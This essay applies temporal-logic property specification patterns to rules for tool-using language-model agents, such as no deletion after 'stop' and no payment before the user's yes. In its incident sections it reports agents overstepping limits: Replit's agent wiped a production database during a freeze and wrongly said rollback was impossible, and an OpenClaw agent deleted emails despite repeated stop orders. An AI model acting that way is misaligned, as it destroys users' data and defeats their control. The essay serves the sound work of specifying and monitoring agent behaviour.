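# Property specification patterns for the requirements of language-model agents

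## The pattern catalogue and the traces of an agent

Property specification patterns are reusable forms, with blanks for events, for stating requirements about what a program does over time. In "S precedes P", for example, S could be "the customer confirms" and P "the shop charges the card", which gives a requirement for a web shop. Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett proposed a catalogue of such patterns in 1998, and in 1999 they compared it with more than 500 requirements that researchers and students had written for real verification work. Most of these requirements fit one of eight patterns.

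The same forms now appear in rules for agents, which are language models that act by calling tools in a loop and reading each result before continuing. Many rules for agents concern order, such as asking before paying or deleting nothing after the user says stop. A payment looks the same whether or not the user agreed to it first, so checking such a rule requires a record of the whole run.

### From tool calls to a trace

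Anthropic's developer documentation page *How tool use works* explains that a language model requests operations and ordinary code runs them. The developer lists the available operations and the form of their inputs. The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. Code runs the operation, and the result goes into the conversation. The application then sends the longer conversation to the model and repeats the cycle for as long as the responses contain tool calls. The loop ends with a final answer or another stopping condition, such as a length limit or a refusal.

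A trace is the finite, ordered record of one such run. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) stores each step as a tool name, its arguments, its result and an index. The paper also describes an agent that answers questions about code and gives the same correct answer in two runs on the same prompt. In one run it searched the repository and read the file first, and in the other it answered without looking anything up. Checking the traces against the rule "a search precedes the answer" distinguishes the two runs, which a score for correct answers cannot do.

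Designers differ on what counts as one step. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give each agent action one position in the trace. They record a tool's result with the call that produced it, and a user's message changes the background information without adding a position. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, alternate calls with their responses and end every run with a special call, `done`.

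The running example from here on is a shopping and mail agent with one event per step. Seven of its events are tool calls:

- `login` opens the user's account.
- `read_order` fetches an order.
- `show` puts the details of the order before the user.
- `pay` and `refund` move money.
- `delete` removes a mail.
- `finish` ends the run.

The other four are messages from the user, `yes`, `no`, `stop` and `resume`, and each of these takes a step of its own. An ordinary run looks like this:

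`login, read_order, show, yes, pay, finish`

Xiao and colleagues count only the agent's actions, so their trace of the same run leaves out `yes` and has five positions, with `pay` directly after `show`. The statement "the step after `show` is a payment" is therefore true of their trace but false of the one above. Anyone who copies a rule from one system to another first has to check which events each system includes in its traces.

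The example omits some work that a real system must do. A model's response may contain several tool calls, so the software has to put them in order to get one event per step. The system must also decide that "fine, go ahead" counts as `yes`. Anand and colleagues use a second language model for this, which they call a labeler. A bare name like `pay` also leaves out whether the call succeeded and what it was for. Their travel agent has one proposition (a yes-or-no statement about one step) for any attempt to book a train and another for a booking that the railway confirmed. It also has separate propositions for each route, so that checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit booking Toronto to Montreal. Plain names are enough for the shopping agent because it handles a single order and its calls succeed.

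### Five operators on one trace

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic for statements about sequences. It adds a few operators to "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if–then" (→). A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and the trace satisfies the formula if the formula is true at the first step.

| Formula | True at a step if | On `login, read_order, show, yes, pay, finish` |
|---|---|---|
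| `G p` (always) | p holds at this step and every later one | `G ¬delete` is true at step 1 |
| `F p` (eventually) | p holds at this step or a later one | `F pay` is true at steps 1 to 5 and false at step 6 |
| `X p` (next) | there is a next step and p holds there | `X pay` is true at step 4 only |
| `p U q` (until) | q holds at this step or a later one, and p holds at every step before that | `¬pay U yes` is true at step 1 |
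| `p W q` (weak until) | p holds until q happens, and to the end if q never happens | `¬delete W resume` is true at step 1, but `¬delete U resume` is false |

Only X and U need definitions of their own. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014), give them in a form that comes to this for a trace with steps 1 to n:

```
X p    is true at step i  if  i < n and p is true at step i+1
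p U q  is true at step i  if  q is true at some step j with i ≤ j ≤ n,
                              and p is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j
F p    =  true U p
G p    =  ¬F ¬p
p W q  =  (p U q) ∨ G p
```

Under these definitions, p need not hold at the step where q first holds, and if q holds immediately, p need never hold at all. The present also counts as part of the future, so `F refund` is already true at the step of the refund. A rule of "at most one refund" must therefore be written `¬F(refund ∧ X F refund)`. Without the X, the formula would forbid even the first refund, because `refund` and `F refund` are both true at that step.

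### What changes when the run ends

Computer scientists first proposed LTL as a language for concurrent programs, and its standard semantics assumes that runs never end, whereas an agent's run does. De Giacomo and Vardi kept the notation but interpreted it over finite traces in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), and found that this changes the meaning of some familiar formulas.

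The most practical change concerns the last step. Suppose a rule says that the step right after a `stop` must not be a deletion, and somebody writes it as `G(stop → X ¬delete)`. Now take this run:

`login, read_order, stop`

If the user says stop at the last step of a run, `G(stop → X ¬delete)` is false even if nobody deleted anything, because X requires a next step. A second operator, weak next, fixes this. It is true at the last step whatever its operand, and otherwise works like X. It can be defined using X, since weak next of p is the same as `¬X ¬p`. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)*, write it `X_w`, and `G(stop → X_w ¬delete)` is correctly true on this run.

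Ordinary X, the strong next operator, is right for a rule that requires something at the next step, and weak next is right for one that forbids something there. For example, if a `show` must come directly after every `pay`, a run whose last step is `pay` has broken the rule, but weak next would accept that last step.

Specialists have made this mistake in published work. DECLARE is a language for describing business processes by constraints, and its designers took their constraint patterns from the catalogue of Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett. One constraint is meant to stop task b from coming directly after task a. De Giacomo and colleagues showed that on finite traces the usual formula, `G(a ↔ X ¬b)`, also stops a from being the last task of the run, a restriction absent from every informal description of DECLARE. Replacing X with weak next removes this restriction.

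Formulas that put G directly in front of F also change meaning on finite runs. On an endless run, `G F show` means that the agent shows the order infinitely often. On a finite run, it means only that the last step is a `show`, because no step follows the last one and a `show` there satisfies `F show` at every earlier step. `F G show` means the same thing on a finite run. De Giacomo and Vardi note that putting a condition between the two operators avoids this problem. For example, `G(pay → F show)` means on both kinds of run that every payment has a `show` after it.

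Rules that look harmless individually can also conflict only because the run ends. An endless run can satisfy both "every `show` has a later `yes`" and "every `yes` has a later `show`" by alternating the two events forever. A finite run with one event per step can satisfy both only if it contains neither event, because the last `show` or `yes` would have no later counterpart. De Giacomo and colleagues use a formula of this shape as their example of one that is satisfiable on infinite traces but not on finite ones.

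De Giacomo and colleagues tested whether the DECLARE patterns keep their meaning when moved from infinite to finite traces. They extended a finite trace for ever with an `end` event, at which every other proposition is false, and used a model checker (a program that tests a formula against all possible behaviours of a model) to determine whether the extension could change a pattern's verdict. It could do so only for the pattern with the faulty X. Response, precedence, existence and "at most once" all passed. Plain `G a` fails the test because a is false throughout the extension, so a rule that something must hold at every step needs a checker that treats the trace as finite.

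### The elevator and the nested formula

Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), started from a practical complaint. Tools for finite-state verification could by then check automatically whether a model of a system met a requirement, but few developers used them. The three thought a main reason was that the user still had to write the requirement in the tool's own logic. Their example is an elevator. Once somebody has called it to a floor, it may arrive at that floor at most twice before it opens its doors there. Anyone can follow the English. In LTL it becomes:

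```
G((call ∧ F open) →
   ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
   ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
   ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
   ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
   (¬atfloor U open))))))))))
```

The formula describes the ride in stages. The elevator is away from the floor, then at it, then away, then at it a second time, then away until the doors open. At each stage, `open ∨` allows the doors to open early and end the count. The condition `F open` limits the rule to calls after which the doors do open. A limit of three would need two more layers. Dwyer and colleagues point out that the formula is hard to read and even harder to write correctly without knowing the idioms of the logic.

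They borrowed their remedy from object-oriented programming, where "design patterns" record how experienced programmers solve recurring problems. Each entry in the catalogue gives a pattern's name, its intent in plain words, formulas in several logics, known uses, and its relations to other patterns. Someone with a requirement finds the matching entry, copies the formula and fills in the blanks. The elevator rule then becomes "at most two arrivals, between call and open". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, their online list, gives the long formula with the letters P, Q and R in place of the elevator's events.

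Filling in blanks has a pitfall for agents, and the elevator formula shows it well. Being at a floor is a state, which may last for many steps, and the formula counts arrivals, meaning changes from "away" to "there". A refund is an event that takes one step. Put `login`, `refund` and `finish` in place of `call`, `atfloor` and `open`, and this run passes a limit of two refunds:

`login, refund, refund, refund, finish`

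The three refunds are consecutive, so they count as one arrival. Chechik and Păun, in *Events in Property Patterns* (1999), found the same mismatch when they tried to use the catalogue on a model of a production cell. Their requirements were about changes, such as a magnet switching off, but the catalogue's LTL formulas were about states. They defined an event as a change of value from one step to the next and rewrote the formulas for five of the patterns.

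### Eight patterns and five scopes

The 1999 version of the catalogue has eight patterns. The table gives a rule for the shopping agent for each pattern, and its formula when the rule covers the whole run.

| Pattern | Meaning | Rule for the agent | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never happens | The agent deletes no mail | `G ¬delete` |
| Universality | P holds throughout | The session always runs under the user's own account | `G own_account` |
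| Existence | P happens at least once | The agent closes the run properly | `F finish` |
| Bounded existence | P happens k times (or at most k, or at least k) | The agent makes at most one refund | `¬F(refund ∧ X F refund)` |
| Precedence | P happens only if S has happened before | No payment before the user's yes | `¬pay W yes` |
| Response | Whenever P happens, S happens later | After a payment the agent shows the order | `G(pay → F show)` |
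| Chain precedence | A sequence of events must come before P (or before a sequence) | Before any payment, a `show` and then a `yes` | `F pay → (¬pay U (show ∧ ¬pay ∧ X(¬pay U yes)))` |
| Chain response | A sequence of events must follow P (or follow a sequence) | After a refund the agent reads the order again and then shows it | `G(refund → F(read_order ∧ X F show))` |

Unlike the other patterns, universality fits an event trace poorly. Each step contains one event, and requiring the same tool call at every step would make little sense, so the rule in the table needs a proposition about the state of the session, `own_account`, which the eleven events do not provide. Dwyer and colleagues noticed the same problem in event-based logics, where universality and absence lose the simple mirror relation they have for states.

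DECLARE and the 1999 catalogue use the term "chain response" differently. In DECLARE it means that b must come at the next step after a, while in the catalogue it means that a whole sequence must follow, with any number of other steps in between.

Every pattern also takes a scope, the part of the run in which it must hold. The five scopes are global, before, after, between and after-until, and events delimit all but the global one. For instance, "No deletion after `stop` until `resume`" is the absence pattern with the after-until scope. The eight patterns and five scopes make forty combinations. Dwyer and colleagues chose patterns that appeared often in the specifications people wrote, and did not claim that the set was complete or the smallest possible.

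People who write rules for agents have ended up with the same forms, sometimes by borrowing them. Elkoussy and Perez say they modelled their rule language directly on DECLARE, which was itself based on the catalogue. Their sample rule, `G(search → F cite)`, is a response pattern. The travel manual of Anand and colleagues requires a distance check before any booking, bans flights once the check has returned less than 500 km, and requires that a booking eventually succeed. In the catalogue's terms, these rules are precedence, absence after an event, and existence.

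### The survey of 1999

In 1998 the catalogue rested on Dwyer and his colleagues' impression that most requirements fall into a few kinds. To test this, they gathered every specification they could find. They took examples from published verification papers, wrote to researchers who had built or used verification tools, posted requests to mailing lists and newsgroups, and added student projects from two rounds of Dwyer's graduate course. This gave them 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, in fields including hardware and communication protocols, user interfaces, avionics, operating systems and databases. They then checked by hand whether each specification matched a pattern, and in which scope, and found that 511 (92%) matched.

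| Pattern | Specifications | Of these, global scope |
|---|---|---|
| Response | 245 | 241 |
| Universality | 119 | 110 |
| Absence | 85 | 41 |
| Precedence | 26 | 25 |
| Existence | 26 | 12 |
| Chain response | 8 | 8 |
| Chain precedence | 1 | 1 |
| Bounded existence | 1 | 0 |
| No pattern | 44 | – |

Response, universality and absence make up about 80% of the sample. Bounded existence, the pattern of the elevator rule that opens Dwyer and colleagues' paper, appeared once. The elevator rule best shows why people need help, but people rarely wrote down requirements of that kind. We can't tell from the counts whether they seldom needed such requirements or were put off by the formula.

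The global scope is nearly as dominant, accounting for 438 specifications, about 80% of the 555 and 86% of those that matched a pattern. In three patterns, however, most specifications cover only part of the run. These are absence (44 of 85), existence (14 of 26) and bounded existence (its only case). Absence rules with a limited scope matter for agents, since "no deletion after the user says stop" is one of them.

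The 92% figure deserves some caution, mostly for reasons given in the paper itself. The paper reasonably counts a specification as a match if it is logically equivalent to one of the catalogue's formulas, but it also counts about ten that were wrong as written, because their intention was clear and fitted a pattern. Since the collection came largely from specialists, these errors are some evidence that the formulas are hard to write. Another 49 matches were variants of the response pattern that first came up in the survey and were then added to the catalogue's notes. In 41 of them, some other event must not occur between stimulus and response, and in the other 8, the response must come at the very next step. Without these 49, the share falls to 462 of 555, or 83%. Thirteen further matches expressed "infinitely often", a requirement that has no counterpart in a run that ends.

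The origin of the sample is a bigger worry. Dwyer and colleagues, their collaborators and their students wrote 304 of the specifications, and other people wrote 251. Dwyer and colleagues compared the two groups and found that response, universality and absence were the most common patterns in both, in the same order, with unmatched specifications in fourth place. Their own group wrote more of the unmatched specifications than the outsiders did, which one would not expect if they had been shaping their examples to fit the patterns.

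A second comparison, between requirements written before and after the catalogue existed, is harder to dismiss. People in the authors' circle wrote 165 of the 304 before and 139 after. All 139 of the later ones matched a pattern. The share with a scope other than global rose from 5% to 33%, and some of the more complex patterns, including chains, appeared only in the later group. People who have a catalogue seem to write what is in it, either because it helps them manage harder requirements or because they avoid requirements it doesn't cover. The 139 are therefore best set aside when judging how well the patterns cover requirements that people write without the catalogue. That leaves 372 matches out of 416, or 89%, so the main finding still holds.

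None of this shows whether the patterns help anyone. Dwyer and colleagues acknowledged this, and asked whether patterns make a logic easier to learn, whether people write specifications faster with them, and whether those specifications are more often correct. They believed the answer was yes in each case, but had not run the experiments with human subjects needed to find out. Their evidence was anecdotal and came mostly from Dwyer's experience teaching a master's-level course.

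## Absence rules and their scopes

An absence rule states what the agent must not do, often during only part of a run, and it is hard to specify which part. For example, "No deletion after the user says stop" leaves unclear whether the agent may delete again if the user later tells it to carry on.

### Three readings of "after stop"

Three of the catalogue's scopes open at an event, and each turns the stop rule into a different formula:

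```
after         G(stop → G ¬delete)
after-until   G((stop ∧ ¬resume) → (¬delete W resume))
between       G((stop ∧ ¬resume ∧ F resume) → (¬delete U resume))
```

With the after scope, the ban lasts from `stop` to the end of the run. With after-until, it lasts to the next `resume`, or to the end of the run if the user never says `resume`. The between scope also runs from `stop` to the next `resume`, but it exists only if that `resume` comes. Four short traces tell the formulas apart:

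| Trace | after | after-until | between |
|---|---|---|---|
| `stop, delete` | violated | violated | satisfied |
| `stop, resume, delete` | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| `stop, delete, resume` | violated | violated | violated |
| `delete, stop` | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

Only the after-until formula gives the verdict most users would expect in every row. The after formula gives the wrong verdict on `stop, resume, delete` because it still forbids deletion after the user has lifted the ban.

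The between formula wrongly accepts `stop, delete`, the run the rule is meant to catch. No `resume` occurs in it, so `F resume` is false at the first step, the "if" part of the formula is false, and the formula as a whole is true. Verification researchers call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the rule counts as kept only because its condition was never met. Adding a `resume` at the end turns the same deletion into a violation. A user who has just watched an agent delete mail against orders is unlikely to say `resume`, so the formula tends to miss violations in the worst runs. The verdict on a deletion also depends on what the user does later, which is awkward for any check that must act while the agent is running.

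Of the three formulas, after is the strictest and between is the least strict. Every run that satisfies after also satisfies after-until, and every run that satisfies after-until also satisfies between. After and after-until give the same result on any run where no `resume` follows a `stop`. After-until and between give the same result when every `stop` has a later `resume`, so tests in which the user always ends by saying `resume` can't detect that between was used by mistake in place of after-until.

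Specification Patterns, the catalogue's website, also gives the scopes as regular expressions over events, and in that notation the two formulas differ by a single word. Here they are with the shopping agent's events filled in:

```
between       ([-stop]*; stop; [-delete,resume]*; resume)*; [-stop]*;
              (stop; [-resume]*)?
after-until   ([-stop]*; stop; [-delete,resume]*; resume)*; [-stop]*;
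              (stop; [-delete,resume]*)?
```

The expression `[-stop]*` matches any number of events other than `stop`, the semicolon means "then", and the question mark makes a group optional. The first group matches each `stop` that is followed by a `resume`, and allows no deletion between them. The group on the lower line matches a final `stop` with no `resume` after it. After that `stop`, the between version allows any event except `resume`, while the after-until version also excludes deletions.

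Two shorter formulas are wrong but easy to mistake for the correct one. `G(stop → ¬delete)` lacks the inner G, so it forbids a deletion only at the same step as the `stop`. With one event per step, the two can never coincide, so the formula is true of every run. `G(stop → (¬delete U resume))` uses the strong until, which requires a later `resume`. It therefore rejects `stop, finish`, even though the agent did exactly as the user asked.

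### When the other scopes are right

*Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* lists the absence pattern in all five scopes. P is the forbidden event, Q starts the scope, and R ends it.

| Scope | Where P must not happen | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Anywhere in the run | `G ¬P` |
| Before R | From the start to the first R, if R comes | `F R → (¬P U R)` |
| After Q | From the first Q to the end | `G(Q → G ¬P)` |
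| Between Q and R | From each Q to the next R, if R comes | `G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (¬P U R))` |
| After Q until R | From each Q to the next R, or to the end | `G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R))` |

None of the five formulas contains the next operator, X, or requires an event to happen at every step, so each means the same on finite and infinite runs.

A shop where only staff may issue refunds would give its agent the global rule `G ¬refund`. A global rule is the easiest to check because the monitor (the program that reads the trace and reports a verdict) doesn't have to detect an event that starts the rule's scope, and nobody has to decide what counts as permission.

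With the before scope, "the agent deletes nothing before it logs in" becomes `F login → (¬delete U login)`. This formula rejects `delete, login` and accepts `login, delete`, but it also accepts `delete, finish`, a run in which the agent deleted mail and never logged in. *Property Specification Scopes*, the catalogue's page on the subject, explains that a scope is optional, and that a specification is true of any run in which its delimiters do not appear. The before scope is therefore right only if a run without the closing event needs no rule. Removing the condition and replacing `U` with `W` gives `¬delete W login`, the precedence pattern, which rejects `delete, finish`.

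The after scope suits events that nothing later can undo. "No payment after `finish`" is `G(finish → G ¬pay)`, which needs no release because a closed run stays closed. The ban on short flights in the travel manual of Anand and colleagues is similar, since the distance will not change.

Between is sometimes the right scope. Suppose the shopping agent could also call `edit`, which changes the order. The user's `yes` should refer to the order as shown, so the agent must not call `edit` between `show` and `yes`. If the user never says `yes`, an edit after `show` does no harm, and the formula correctly allows it.

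### The first and last step of a scope

The catalogue's convention is that a scope includes the step at which it opens and excludes the step at which it closes. The formulas already follow this convention. For example, `¬delete W resume` must hold at the step of the `stop` and covers that step, so a deletion there would be a violation. A deletion at the step of the `resume` is allowed because the obligation has ended.

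With one event per step, the convention changes nothing, since `delete` can never share a step with `stop` or `resume`. It begins to matter in systems that put several events into one step. A model may request several tool calls at once, for instance. In the traces of Xiao and colleagues, user messages have no position of their own, so a designer who wanted a `stop` in such a trace would have to attach it to an agent action, either the one before it or the one after it. The choice decides whether the after-until formula is right:

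| What happened within one step | Right verdict | Formula's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| User says stop, then the agent deletes | violated | violated |
| Agent deletes, then the user says stop | satisfied | violated |
| During a ban, user says resume, then the agent deletes | satisfied | satisfied |
| During a ban, agent deletes, then the user says resume | violated | satisfied |

The formula is correct only when the message came before the action. A designer can therefore keep the catalogue's formulas by recording each message in the same step as the action that follows it, or can move the scope's boundaries instead. The formula `G((stop ∧ ¬resume) → X_w(¬delete W resume))`, where `X_w` is the weak next operator, excludes the opening step from the ban. Writing `¬delete W (resume ∧ ¬delete)` on the right-hand side extends the ban to the closing step.

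A step might also contain both `stop` and `resume`. The catalogue's formula then treats the ban as lifted, so a deletion at the following step passes. The condition `¬resume` is not responsible for this, because in the absence pattern it makes no difference: `¬delete W resume` is true at once wherever `resume` is. (The condition does matter in other patterns, such as existence.) For a stop rule, the cautious choice in a tie is to let the stop win, and this formula does so:

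```
G(stop → (¬delete ∧ X_w(¬delete W resume)))
```

Some software instead stores the ban as a state, such as a flag `frozen` that is true from each `stop` up to the step before the next `resume`. The rule then needs no opening or closing event and becomes the global rule `G ¬(frozen ∧ delete)`. This is often the simplest way to write an after-until rule, although the code that sets the flag must still track `stop` and `resume`.

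Errors can arise when a specification keeps the flag but uses its change to open a scope. Chechik and Păun define such a change as "false now, true at the next step", which places it one step before the flag is first true. Their after formula for this case compensates with an extra X. For the stop rule, it is `G((¬frozen ∧ X frozen) → X G ¬delete)`. Without the second X, the formula would reject `delete, stop`, even though the deletion came before the ban. Even with it, the formula wrongly accepts `stop, delete`, because the flag is already true at the first step and so never changes.

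### A second stop

Users repeat themselves, especially when an agent does not react. In the after-until formula, each `stop` creates its own obligation, and the next `resume` ends all open obligations, so the run `stop, stop, resume, delete` is acceptable. The run `stop, resume, stop, delete` violates the rule because the second `stop` restores the ban on deletion. The between formula would accept this run because no `resume` follows the second `stop`.

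This is probably what a user means by saying "stop" three times. It is wrong if the two `stop` messages concern different things, such as mail from the bank and mail from the family, and the `resume` releases only one of them. Each event would then need to specify what it refers to. Requiring as many `resume`s as `stop`s would not be a good substitute, and LTL cannot express that requirement without an upper limit on the count.

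The catalogue's before and after scopes count from the first occurrence of the delimiting event, but *Property Specification Scopes* notes that one could equally count from the last. For the stop rule, that would be a serious mistake. In the run `stop, delete, stop`, the agent disobeyed the first message and the user repeated it. Counted from the last `stop`, the run contains no forbidden deletion, so the rule would miss the violation because the user repeated the order.

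For other rules, however, a repeated opening event should start the scope afresh. Take the rule against edits between `show` and `yes` again, and this run:

`show, edit, show, yes`

The agent changed the order and then showed the new version, which the user accepted. Nothing is wrong, yet the between formula rejects the run, because the scope that the first `show` opened stays open until `yes` and contains the edit. The formula has to pick out the last `show` before each `yes`:

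```
G((show ∧ X(¬show U yes)) → (¬edit U yes))
```

The condition now holds only at a `show` that is followed by a `yes` with no other `show` in between. The formula accepts the run above and still rejects `show, edit, yes`.

### A deletion already under way

A tool call takes time, but the formulas assume that each event happens at one step, so the designer must decide whether `delete` marks the start of the call or its completion. If a `stop` arrives during the call, marking the start gives the trace `delete, stop`, which satisfies the rule, while marking the completion gives `stop, delete`, which violates it.

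Call starts are the better choice for a rule the agent is supposed to obey, because the agent can decline to start a call but often cannot take one back. Measuring how much mail disappeared after the order requires call completions. Recording starts and completions as separate events supports both the rule and the measurement.

Cancelling the running call may help, but it isn't guaranteed to stop the work. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, the software that made a request can send a notice to cancel it, but the notice may arrive after the tool's server has finished the work. The server is also allowed to ignore the notice if it cannot cancel the request. If the server does cancel the request, it should send no response, and the requesting software should ignore any response that arrives after the notice. The trace may then contain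 a `delete` without a result, in which case it doesn't show whether the mail still exists.

When a `stop` takes effect is just as uncertain. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the documentation of a personal assistant agent, describes what happens to an ordinary message that arrives during a run. When the software runs calls one after another, it starts the first without checking for new messages, lets a running call finish, and then skips the rest if a message is waiting. When it runs calls in parallel, it starts them together and checks for messages only after all have finished.

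Suppose the model has requested three deletions in sequence and the user's message arrives just before the first one starts. The first email is still deleted, and a trace that records the message on arrival reads `stop, delete`. The software's design causes this violation, not a decision by the model. If the message arrives just after a parallel batch has started, all three emails are deleted, but a trace that records each deletion when it starts reads `delete, delete, delete, stop`, which satisfies the rule. OpenClaw therefore has a separate command, `/stop`, to abort work in progress, and warns that a request in ordinary language does not confirm that the run has stopped.

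The software receives the user's stop message after it is sent, and the model reads it later still. Recording `stop` in the trace when the model reads the message is fair to the model, which cannot obey a message it has not seen. However, deletions that happened while the message was waiting then don't count as violations. A check of the whole system should therefore use the time when the software received the message.

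### Replit's agent and the code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs. Fortune (2025), drawing on his posts, reported that the agent wiped a live database of more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during a "code and action freeze". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called the deletion unacceptable. Lemkin later recovered the data by hand, despite a message from the agent that a rollback would not work.

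Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives the wording of the freeze as "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". That calls for the after-until scope, with the declaration of the freeze as the opening event and the permission as the closing one:

```
G((freeze ∧ ¬permit) → (¬change W permit))
```

An after rule would have kept the project frozen even if Lemkin had given permission. The run would have satisfied a between rule, because he never gave permission. The wording could also mean that every change needs its own permission. The rule would then be a confirmation rule, and a single `permit` must not allow all later changes.

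Analytics India Magazine reported that the instruction was in a directive file. Text in a file is not an event in the run, so a monitor checking the formula would have found no `freeze` event to open the scope and would have reported the rule as satisfied. The same happens when a user declares a freeze in one run and the agent makes the change in the next, because each run has its own trace. The remedy in both cases is to check `¬change W permit` from the first step, so that the ban is in force when the run begins.

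The proposition `change` is another weak point. The agent said it saw an empty database and assumed that "the push" would be safe. This account deserves some doubt, since the agent was also wrong about the rollback. If it is right, though, the destructive command did not look like a deletion, and a rule about calls named `delete` would have missed it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) describes the instruction as one not to change any code without permission. Read literally, that would not cover a database command, so whoever defines `change` has to decide what the freeze covers.

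The agent already had the rule in plain English. Checking a formula after the run would have revealed the violation only once the data was gone. Only a gate (a monitor that can refuse a tool call before it runs) between the agent and the database could have prevented the loss.

Replit's main repair went further and removed the need for a scope. Masad announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from production databases. For an agent that works only in development, this amounts to the global rule "no change to production data", which holds whether or not anyone has declared a freeze. However, permission given during the run can no longer lift the rule. Masad also said the company was working on a mode in which users can plan with the agent without risk to their code.

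### OpenClaw and the deleted inbox

The second incident closely resembles the running example. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked her OpenClaw agent to go through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. The agent began deleting mail instead. Willison (2026) reproduced her posts and described her screenshot of the chat, in which she wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that she lost hundreds of emails and stopped the agent by killing the processes on the computer that ran it. These details come from Yue's own account and screenshot. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*,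 also relied on her posts, and no log of the run has appeared.

Her original request included "don't action until I tell you to". This is an after-until rule, whose scope opens with the request and closes when she tells the agent to act. The later messages didn't say what would end the prohibition, so the after and after-until scopes fit them equally well. In outline, the incident is the trace `stop, delete`. Since she never told the agent to continue, the after and after-until formulas would both have rejected this trace, while the between formula would have accepted it.

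Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost as a result. In compaction, the software shortens the older part of a conversation when the conversation no longer fits into the model's context. A formula would have helped if a gate had enforced it, because a gate keeps its own record of whether the ban is in force, and compaction does not change that record.

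A gate would still have had to recognise the deletions. The screenshot shows the agent using a general tool to run commands, so the word `delete` need not appear in the name of any call. One command included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". If a loop like that starts before the `stop`, a trace that records only when calls start will contain one `delete`, however many mails the loop removes afterwards.

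OpenClaw's code change *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the earlier version treated a message as a command to abort only if it was `/stop` or consisted of exactly one of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit or interrupt. None of Yue's three `stop` messages matches. What happened to other messages depended on the settings. According to OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of the queue documentation from January 2026, messages sent during a run wait until it ends by default.

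If Yue's installation worked this way, the model may never have read her orders while it was deleting. A trace that recorded messages when the model read them would then have contained no `stop` and satisfied all three formulas. Her first instruction would still have counted if the trace included it.

OpenClaw's developers responded by expanding what counts as a stop command. The OpenClaw release notes for version 2026.2.24-beta.1 list "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" among the new phrases, and the program now also ignores punctuation at the end of a message. The current list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* contains all three of Yue's messages. This corrects the definition of the proposition `stop` but leaves the rule unchanged. The agent told Yue that it had saved a "hard rule" to show its plan and get approval before acting. However, a saved note cannot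 block a tool call, because it is still text for the model to follow, like the instruction it had already failed to follow.

If a stop command ends the run, a rule with the after scope holds trivially for that run, because no further step can break it. Replit now has a Stop button that does this, separate from the messages users send to a working agent. But the user's next message may start a new run, whose trace contains no `stop`. If the ban is meant to last, the software has to carry it into the new run and check `¬delete W resume` from the first step, as with Lemkin's freeze.

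## Precedence rules and confirmation before payment

ChatGPT can work in a browser on a remote computer, where it fills in forms and completes tasks on websites for the user. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, it asks for confirmation in chat before actions that could be hard to reverse or could commit the user financially or legally. One of the examples is "making a payment". For the shopping agent this becomes "no payment before the user's yes", an instance of the precedence pattern:

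```
¬pay W yes
```

The weak until is the right operator because the user may decline. With U, the formula would reject `show, no, finish`, a run in which the user said no and the agent paid nothing.

OpenAI promises only that the agent will ask for confirmation. If the formula required only that the agent ask before paying, the agent could receive a `no` and pay anyway, so the formula has to require a `yes` before the payment.

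A precedence rule suits an agent that may pay only with the user's consent, but other companies have chosen other patterns for purchases. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* lists purchases among the actions that its browser agent may not take even with the user's permission, which is the absence rule `G ¬pay`. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, the agent may ask the user to take over and finalise a financial transaction, in which case the user makes the payment. Google also warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission.

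### One yes and every later payment

The formula `¬pay W yes` correctly rejects `pay, yes` and accepts `yes, pay`. It also accepts this run:

`yes, pay, pay, pay`

The formula forbids payment only until the first `yes`. If an agent then repeats a payment because the shop responded slowly, the user pays twice and the rule is still satisfied.

The catalogue's page *Precedence Property Pattern* notes that the pattern does not require each consequent to have its own enabling event. Dwyer and colleagues warned in 1999 that precedence and response do not guarantee "a one-to-one correspondance" between the two events. Their example is a lock that a system grants only in response to a request. Under plain precedence, a single request would allow any number of grants. They suggested adding the restriction with a constrained variation of the pattern, in which some other event must not occur between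 the two.

Plain precedence is still right for a permission that is meant to last. In Anthropic's browser agent, "Always allow actions on this site" works this way, giving ongoing permission for a website, while "Allow this action" covers a single action, after which the agent asks again. Even with ongoing permission, the agent needs explicit approval to download a file or enter sensitive information.

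Permission to use a website and approval of an important action on it need separate propositions, because OpenAI tells users that the first does not replace the second. If the software that labels messages recorded both as `yes`, a user who let the agent open a shop's website would have permitted every payment there. A "yes, go ahead" in the text of a web page must not count as `yes` either, because under OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, instructions from a website cannot authorise sensitive actions.

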